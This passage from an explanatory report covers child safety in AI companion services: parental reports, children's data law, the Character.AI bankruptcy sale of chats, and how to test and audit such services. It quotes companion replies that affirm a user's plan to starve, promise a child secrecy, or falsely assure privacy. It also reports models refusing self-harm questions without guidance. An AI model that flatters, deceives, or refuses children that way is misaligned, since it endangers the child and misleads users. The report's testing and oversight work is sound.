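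The two groups agreed more on what a report should contain, and both wanted context and advice rather than a raw transcript. One participant proposed a risk level with guidance on how to discuss the problem, and another wanted statistics on recurring behaviour. Parents also asked for settings with concrete examples, because they can't tell from a label like "Level 2" whether it allows hand-holding or kissing. They disagreed about how much to allow, so one setting would not suit every family.

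These are opinions about a report that nobody had yet built. In practice, a parent who wants to know everything may stop reading after many alerts. The sample was small, self-selected and entirely American, and some of the parents may have had adult children, since parents of anyone aged 13 to 21 could take part. Yu and colleagues recruited the experts through an online panel, where a relevant degree could be enough to qualify, and four of the 13 completed only part of the study. People who were both parents and experts counted as experts, which makes the two groups harder to compare. Most importantly, the researchers did not interview any teenagers about being supervised.

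### What teenagers say about supervision

Yu and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which parents and teenagers agreed that teenagers need privacy but disagreed about what it covers. The parents thought they should be able to monitor any digital possession, while the teenagers strongly defended the privacy of their text messages. A chat with a character probably feels even more private than a text, because there is no friend who could repeat it.

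According to other cited studies, heavy surveillance is linked to a loss of trust and hinders teenagers from learning to manage risks themselves. One expert interviewed thought young people wouldn't willingly use a service that logged every conversation for their parents: "They wouldn't feel safe, because they'd feel like they're just being monitored." They might move to an unsupervised service instead.

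A routine report, like a crisis alert, can endanger a child whose home is unsafe. A boy who has asked a character whether he might be gay could face punishment if a summary mentions it. Reporting only broad topics gives such children some protection, though a suspicious parent could still react badly to a topic like "self-identity". An operator could protect them further by never reporting sexual orientation, gender identity or what a child says about family members.

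Letting teenagers see exactly what their parents see, as Meta does, is easy and keeps them from discovering later that their parents saw more than they knew. Meta also publishes conversation starters and suggests that parents go through the topics with their teenager instead of checking alone. In the FOSI survey, nine in ten children felt able to tell their parents about something online that made them feel unsafe. If this also holds for chats with characters, most parents would lose little by asking their child about the chats first. The remaining tenth are harder to help, because a report would go to the parents they don't feel able to tell.

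How much parents can see should also depend on the child's age. A parent who sits beside a six-year-old sees the whole conversation anyway, and few people would object. For a 16-year-old, it seems fair to limit parents to time spent, broad topics and emergency alerts. Full transcripts would give parents more information, but they would also take away the private outlet that both parents and psychologists valued in the interviews.

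### What operators hold, and the rules on it

The operator holds a child's full chats, however little of them parents see. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) describes stored chats about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sexually explicit conversations that characters drew children into. Each chat is linked to a profile and to technical data such as an IP address, which can indicate roughly where someone lives. Character.AI also kept risk scores for users it had flagged. A service that looks for patterns could at least keep dated labels instead of the child's words, and delete the labels after a few months.

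Users may not realise that anyone keeps these chats. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI character posing as a therapist promised that whatever the user shared "stays just between you and me". That reply fitted the therapist role, but it isn't evidence of how the operator handled the data.

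The main US federal law on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998. It applies to online services aimed at children under 13, and to other services that actually know a user is under 13. These services must get a parent's verifiable consent, for example through a signed form or a card payment, before collecting a child's personal information. The parent can later review the information, have it deleted and refuse further collection. A revised rule, which services had to follow by April 2026, also requires separate consent to share the information with third parties, unless the service depends on that sharing. It also bars services from keeping the information indefinitely.

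COPPA has two large gaps for character services. It doesn't protect anyone aged 13 to 17, and a general service that bans under-13s but never checks ages can claim not to know that younger children use it. California's age signal will make that claim harder from January 2027, at least when a child's phone sends the range "under 13". Kentucky is suing Character.AI partly under the state's own consumer data protection act, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz notes. The state alleges that the company failed to get parental consent for children under 13, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed that use.

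Adam's Law partly fills the first gap in California, because its limits on selling children's data and targeting advertising cover everyone under 18. The advertising rule matters because a character may learn what a child is ashamed of, which is worth more to an advertiser than a list of her favorite films. An operator that must keep conversations about serious self-harm for three years under the law should store them separately, give very few staff access, and delete ordinary chats much sooner.

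Training is the hardest use of data to undo. According to Jones, Character.AI discloses that it trains its models on users' interactions and that this data may contain personal information. Training adjusts a model's numbers slightly in response to each text, so an engineer has no single place in the model to remove Ines's chats from. Deleting the stored copies of her chats doesn't change the model, and people can sometimes get a model to reproduce personal details from its training data.

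Regulators have occasionally ordered companies to delete the models as well. In 2022 the weight-loss company WW and its children's app Kurbo had to delete specified children's data and any algorithm built with personal information collected from under-13s through the app. An earlier Federal Trade Commission order against the photo app Everalbum required the same for models built on users' faces. Retraining a large language model without the prohibited data could cost a character service more than it can afford, so leaving minors' chats out of training from the start is far cheaper.

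### The sale of Character.AI's chats

A company's privacy promises become less reliable in bankruptcy, because it needs money and may soon cease to exist. Character.AI told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money, but its chats were among the assets on offer.

Character.AI's contract with the opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs, signed on 16 November, required a court order letting the chats move without anyone's further consent. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, explains that Character.AI's promises in the contract about user consent and age checks lapsed once the sale closed. The buyer committed to no privacy or safety rules afterwards, and wanted protection from liability for anything that had happened in users' chats before the sale.

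Later in November, 42 attorneys general objected. They argued that the buyer could ignore users' requests to delete their data and could pass the data to a new owner without telling users or the court. They pointed out that bankruptcy doesn't suspend other laws, including the federal rule on children under 13. They asked the court to reject the bidder and the terms, and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. Jones reports that they also wanted to exclude the models trained on such data.

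As a safeguard, American bankruptcy law may require a privacy expert to report to the court on whether a sale of consumers' personal information is legal. Bradley, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, collected such reports from 141 court dockets between 2005 and 2020, so the process is well established. In this case the expert, Lucy Thomson, was appointed on 18 November, 13 days before the auction. Jones argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew how Character.AI had built its models. The company had told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where the training data came from and which consents applied.

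The terms announced on 2 December met one of the states' main demands. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* states that no accounts of under-18 users, or data associated with them, will go to Smirks and Pangs. Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will move with the platform so people can keep using them. Character.AI rejected reports that it was selling data to a data buyer, on the grounds that the new owner intends to run the service. The distinction is fair, but an operator can also misuse chats, and the announcement contains only a general commitment to high privacy standards.

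The exclusion for minors is also narrower than it sounds. It presumably depends on the ages Character.AI has on file, so the chats of a 14-year-old who registered as an adult would move with the rest. Someone who was 16 in 2023 is an adult now, and it is unclear from the announcement whether what she wrote at 16 counts as a minor's data. It is also unclear what will happen to the excluded chats, which could still leak if nobody deletes them. The sale includes the AI models, along with whatever they learned from children.

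As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved the sale, which Character.AI expected to complete around the end of the month. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs falls through, the backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, may buy the platform instead, and the announcement doesn't mention whether that sale would also exclude minors' data. The court could settle the question by writing the exclusion into its order and setting a deadline for deleting the children's chats.

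## Testing a service before and after release

A guard model, a crisis protocol and a character's instructions can each pass a separate test and still fail together. For example, the guard model may detect that a child has stopped eating and add an instruction to be careful, but the character may continue the story. To find such failures, an operator has to test the whole service many times, using it as a child would, and grade the results.

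### The procedure

The operator first chooses which harms to test for. It can draw them from the law, expert guidelines, complaints it has received and incidents at other companies. Kong gave a language model descriptions of 13 incidents from public databases and had it write five requests the user might have made in each. As with a guard model's labels, every harm needs a narrow definition, such as a character saying it would be hurt if the user left.

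Next the operator writes simulated users and situations. A language model normally plays the user from a short description of someone, such as a 13-year-old who has quarrelled with her best friend and wants the character to take her side. The situations should cover several levels of danger, since companions in the Singapore study did worst once a user had a suicide plan. Some should be harmless, because otherwise a character that refused to discuss anything would get a perfect score.

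Test conversations should be about as long as real ones. Yu and colleagues collected 344 chats from 15 young people for YouthSafe, which averaged 11.67 turns. The participants chose which chats to share, so the true average may differ, but one or two replies are clearly too few. The operator should test the finished service through an account that the service treats as a minor's, so that the usual instructions, filters and memory settings all apply.

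A person or an AI model then grades each conversation. The operator should set the pass mark before seeing any results, or it will be tempted to pick one the service meets. For example, the operator might accept excessive flattery in 2% of conversations but no replies that encourage self-harm.

A pass applies only to the version tested, so the operator has to repeat the test after each change to the model, instructions or filters. KORA, a project that publishes child-safety tests for AI, describes a developer that rewrote its standing instructions to the model and ran the tests again to check the effect. Developers should not see all the test scenarios, because they may fix the model's answers to those and little else.

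Automated tests mostly find harms that somebody thought to list. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, and found that 81% covered only risks defined in advance. Human testers can follow up on anything odd they notice, as ParentsTogether Action's researchers could in their 50 hours of chat. Human testers can also bring clinical knowledge. For *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media worked with psychiatrists at Stanford to test five AI therapy apps in more than 3,100 exchanges.

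### Why the first reply is not enough

CompanionEval, which Liao and colleagues published in October 2026 with their guard model CompanionGuard, measures how conversation length affects safety. The team divided 13 kinds of harm into 135 specific behaviours. They then created 1,300 settings, 100 for each kind of harm. Each setting pairs a simulated user, built from traits such as age, mood and number of close friends, with a matching character and situation.

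Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and was instructed to press for the harmful behaviour. The model playing the character was given only its character card and the conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the character had produced that behaviour. The team ran all 1,300 settings on ten models, with separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. The average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.80% at one turn to 28.14% at seven.

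| Model playing the character | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.7% | 8.4% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.7% | 6.9% | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.0% | 20.1% | 27.4% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 25.6% | 32.8% | 39.0% |
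| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 35.1% | 44.1% | 49.8% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.2% | 39.7% | 48.6% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 40.5% | 51.3% | 57.9% |

Some increase was inevitable with more turns. Among the unsafe seven-turn conversations, 16% went wrong in the first reply, 40% in the second or third, 28% in the fourth or fifth, and 16% in the last two. Testing only the first reply would have missed more than four in five of these failures. New failures were becoming rarer by the seventh turn, perhaps because the weaker models had already failed, but some still occurred.

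Short tests can also hide differences between models. MiniMax-M3 and MiMo V2.6 Pro both failed in under 3% of one-turn conversations, but at seven turns MiniMax-M3 failed nearly twice as often as MiMo V2.6 Pro. The worst model at seven turns failed more than ten times as often as the best, so an operator's choice of model matters a great deal.

These rates come from users who were trying to provoke failures, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one. The models also ran without an operator's instructions or filters, so a finished service might do better or worse. The character services in Wei and colleagues' study did worse. CompanionEval's simulated users range from schoolchildren to older adults, and the published results don't show the children separately.

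The list of 13 harms was not written with children in mind either. One of the harms is infidelity, in which a character declares its love for somebody other than the user, but if the user were 14, any romance with the character would be a failure. GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest model overall, declared love for somebody else in 27% of the conversations that tested for infidelity.

### When the character is too supportive

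Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika and Character.AI as finished services. They wrote nine personas. Eight were a man and a woman with each of four conditions: depression, an anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and an eating disorder. The ninth was a man from the incel community, an online subculture hostile to women. A clinical psychologist chose the most suitable description for each persona. The personas first exchanged 40 rounds of small talk with the companion, because it might treat a new user differently from a familiar one. They then went through a total of 25 high-risk scenarios, each up to 15 turns long.

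An AI model rated 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies and 35.7% of Character.AI's 1,586 replies as harmful. Few of these replies were hostile. The common failure was supportive mirroring, in which the character echoes and affirms whatever the user says. About 91% of Replika's replies did this, usually without harm. But when a persona said it planned to do something dangerous, 72% of Replika's supportive replies and 60% of Character.AI's were harmful. When one persona with an eating disorder planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika answered, "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what."

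A test needs users who ask the service to approve of something harmful, and a grader who reads each reply together with the message before it. Replika seldom set a limit or changed the subject, but when it did, its replies were rarely harmful.

The overall percentages depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. None of Replika's replies was harmful in the four scenarios written for anxiety, but 62.5% were harmful in two of the four written for eating disorders. The Character.AI figure comes from only two characters, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend", which the researchers picked as fairly neutral. The study's rates can't be compared with CompanionEval's because the study counted harmful replies, while CompanionEval counted unsafe conversations. Juneja and Lomidze chose their personas for particular vulnerabilities, not for age, so the study doesn't show how the services treat children.

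### Tests written for children

Two early child-safety benchmarks appeared in 2025. Safe-Child-LLM distinguishes between two age groups but, according to Kong, reuses questions that were not written for child safety. Khoo, Chua and Shong based MinorBench partly on how pupils at a middle school used and misused a chatbot. It measures whether models refuse questions unsuitable for children, and results varied substantially across the six models tested.

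Refusing is often the wrong response to a child. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) presents KIDBench, a benchmark for ages 7 to 11 that scores answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, simple wording and emotional support. A child who asks how babies are made should get a short, true answer without adult detail. In 84% of the answers about self-harm, the model refused without giving adequate guidance, and a benchmark that only counted refusals would have passed those answers.

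Telling a child to talk to an adult can also be a mistake. Arif and colleagues examined 65 answers to questions suggesting that a parent or relative might be harming the child. About a quarter recommended a parent or family member without ruling out the one who might be responsible, and only 31% clearly suggested someone else.

KIDBench has three versions of each test: one with no sign that the user is a child, one with hints in the question, and one that states the child's age range. All 13 models scored higher with hints and highest when given the age range. The average gain from the first version to the last was 1.67 points on the five-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the test's design, since nothing in the first version would lead a model to use words suited to an eight-year-old. But Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety and the Results are Concerning*, reports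 a similar pattern on KORA's benchmark, where scores rose by 26 points on average. Passing an age range to a model takes almost no effort, so an operator that receives an age signal should do it.

Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, simulated users in four age groups, giving the younger ones simpler vocabulary, shorter messages and less predictable behaviour. Four models averaged 0.715 out of 1 for safety with users aged 6 to 8 and 0.797 with those aged 9 to 11, the highest average of any group. The scoring weights the same qualities differently by age, which may explain some of the gap.

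Age also affects what counts as a warning sign. Murali and colleagues' word filter rates "meet up" as high-risk for the youngest group but neutral for ages 15 to 17. The neutral rating seems too relaxed for a service with adult characters who flirt. In KORA's three age bands, children aged 7 to 9 are expected to trust authority and misjudge consequences, those aged 10 to 12 to give more ambiguous signs of risk, and teenagers to state risks more openly but mix them with questions of identity and strong emotion.

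KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* extends the testing to 11 finished apps, including Character.AI and Meta AI. Simulated users aged 10 to 17 held 1,144 conversations, and the judge failed 47% of them. One app told a lonely ten-year-old, "No judging, no leaving, ever. Secret's safe with me." KORA also checked each app's sign-up, settings and safety features, which generally looked safer than the conversations. Meta AI gave a teenager with anorexia the number of a helpline that closed in 2023. A model judge could easily approve such a reply, so a person has to check that helpline numbers work.

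Most of these benchmarks test a general assistant without a persona. An operator would have to put the same questions to its own characters, because Bram, the invented ship's cook, may answer Ines differently than the model would on its own.

### Whether simulated children talk like real ones

A language model plays the child in these tests, and its realism is hard to check. For KIDBench, three people read 100 of the simulated child's messages and rated 70% clearly childlike, 26% slightly off and 4% not childlike. Murali and colleagues compared their simulated children with CHILDES, a database of transcribed children's speech, and found no significant difference in sentence length, variety of words or grammatical complexity. This is fairly weak evidence, because a small test can miss real differences, and children may not type to a chatbot the way they talk to people. The researchers claim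 only that their simulated children are plausible, and note that there is no large collection of children's conversations with AI to compare them with.

The choice of simulator can change the measured rate of unsafe conversations several-fold. On 130 of CompanionEval's settings, three models averaged 5.1% unsafe conversations when GPT-4o mini played the user and 18.7% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. Liao and colleagues chose Gemini because it exposed the most failures, which suits finding weaknesses but not estimating how common they are in ordinary use. An operator comparing two versions of its service has to use the same simulator for both.

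Simulators also have their own safety rules. Gemini's filter cut short 819 of CompanionEval's 52,000 conversations. That is only 1.6%, but those conversations may have been among the most serious.

KORA acknowledges that its short simulated conversations miss bonds that build over weeks. An operator could make simulated users more realistic by asking teenagers to review the simulated messages and by basing situations on chats that young people have agreed to share. Adam's Law requires tests with real children and parents by January 2028 and every two years after that, but only to see whether they can find and use the safety features.

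### Checking the model judge

People can check a model judge by labelling a sample of conversations and comparing their labels with the judge's. For CompanionEval, people labelled 390 conversations. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, had an agreement score with them of 0.95 out of 1, after correcting for chance. It rated 18.7% of the conversations unsafe, while the people rated 17.3% unsafe.

A judge's good overall score can hide a serious weakness. GPT-4o, another candidate for judge, had an agreement with people of 0.78 across all 390 conversations, but only 0.11 on those in which Gemini 3.8 Flash played the character. In that group, people found about six unsafe conversations and GPT-4o flagged about seven, but the published figures imply that only one conversation was in both sets. A safe service produces few failures, so a sample of its conversations is a weak test of whether a judge can recognise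 them. The operator should add many known failures to the sample, for example from older versions of the service.

Overall accuracy can mislead for the same reason. Juneja and Lomidze's judge, GPT-5, matched their labels of harmful and harmless replies on 86.8% of 250 exchanges. If 15.2% of those replies were harmful, as in the Replika test overall, a judge that labeled every reply harmless would have scored 84.8%. Operators should report separately how many harmful replies the judge missed and how many harmless ones it flagged.

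Arif and colleagues have not checked KIDBench's scores directly against experts' scores. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was stricter on average than the six alternatives. They consider strictness useful when missing harm is worse than raising a false alarm, but acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee accuracy.

### How many conversations are enough

Suppose an operator runs 300 independent test conversations and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time comes from

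(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If 300 test conversations produce no failures, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, 100,000 conversations would contain about 1,000 failures. When no test fails, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations without a failure. If one of the 300 conversations fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

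The calculation holds only if the tests are independent and the judge misses nothing. Three hundred slight variations on ten situations provide much less information than 300 different situations. A judge that misses a fifth of failures raises the limit from 1% to about 1.25%. The result is also weak evidence about real use if the test conversations are unlike real ones.

Some published tests are too small to support conclusions about a single harm. KORA held 104 conversations with each app, four for each of 26 risks. An app that passes all four conversations for a risk could plausibly still have a failure rate of just over 50% on that risk. If an app fails about half of all its conversations, its overall score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so apps with similar scores may be equally safe. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure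 without a margin of error.

### After release

Once children are using the service, the operator can check its test results against real conversations. It should review a random sample from minors' accounts, including conversations that the guard model passed, because reviewers can't find what the model misses by reading only flagged conversations. This review intrudes on children's privacy even if reviewers never see a name. The operator should tell users about the review, limit the number of reviewers and delete the sample afterwards.

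The sample also shows how often each subject comes up. Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying a test's failure rate by that frequency. In an invented example, characters fail 2% of tests about self-harm and 10% of tests about romance. If self-harm comes up in one in 1,000 real conversations and romance in one in ten, 100,000 conversations would contain about two failures on self-harm and 1,000 on romance. The two self-harm failures could still matter more than the 1,000 romance failures, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in the review distinguished between levels of severity.

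Parents, teachers and doctors may notice harms that tests and samples miss. From July 2027, Adam's Law requires operators that admit children to give outsiders a way to report incidents, and the attorney general must open a separate channel for complaints by January 2028. When staff confirm an incident, they should search for similar conversations and add the situation to the test, so that they notice if the problem returns in a later version.

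### What an auditor needs to see

Under Adam's Law, as GovBuddy reproduces it, the auditor may see all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor's report must describe the operator's policies and safeguards, how the operator tested whether the safeguards work, and any material departures from the law. The operator may restrict copying and note-taking to protect trade secrets and privacy.

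The statute contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. If it doesn't, the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, and the operator may not make payment depend on the findings. The other version omits these rules, presumably because AB 1405 has its own. Under either version, the operator hires the auditor, who may hope to be hired again.

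Neither version expressly requires the auditor to use the chatbot. An auditor who only read documents could confirm that a crisis protocol exists, but not that it works on a 13-year-old's account. A thorough auditor would ask for test accounts set to several ages and try situations the operator had never seen. They would also need the original test conversations, the judge's instructions and error rates, a dated list of changes to the service, and a sample of minors' real chats with identifying details removed. The records should include failed and abandoned tests, because a summary might not show that the service passed only on the tenth attempt.

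Operators publish little of this now. Meta and OpenAI mostly describe their safeguards and occasionally give a figure, such as OpenAI's 9% rate of failing to direct people to help. Herlin points out that only AI companies can see what children ask and when they show distress, and calls on them to share anonymised data. KORA publishes its conversations and scoring method, so a company can check a grade it disagrees with, but outsiders cannot check a company's internal tests in the same way.

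Adam's Law will improve this only slightly, because operators can keep their risk assessments private and publish only general summaries. They are free to publish more. For each harm, they could give the number and length of the test conversations, the simulated users' ages, the number of failures and the share of failures the judge is known to miss. This would fit on a page and reveal nothing that a child had written.
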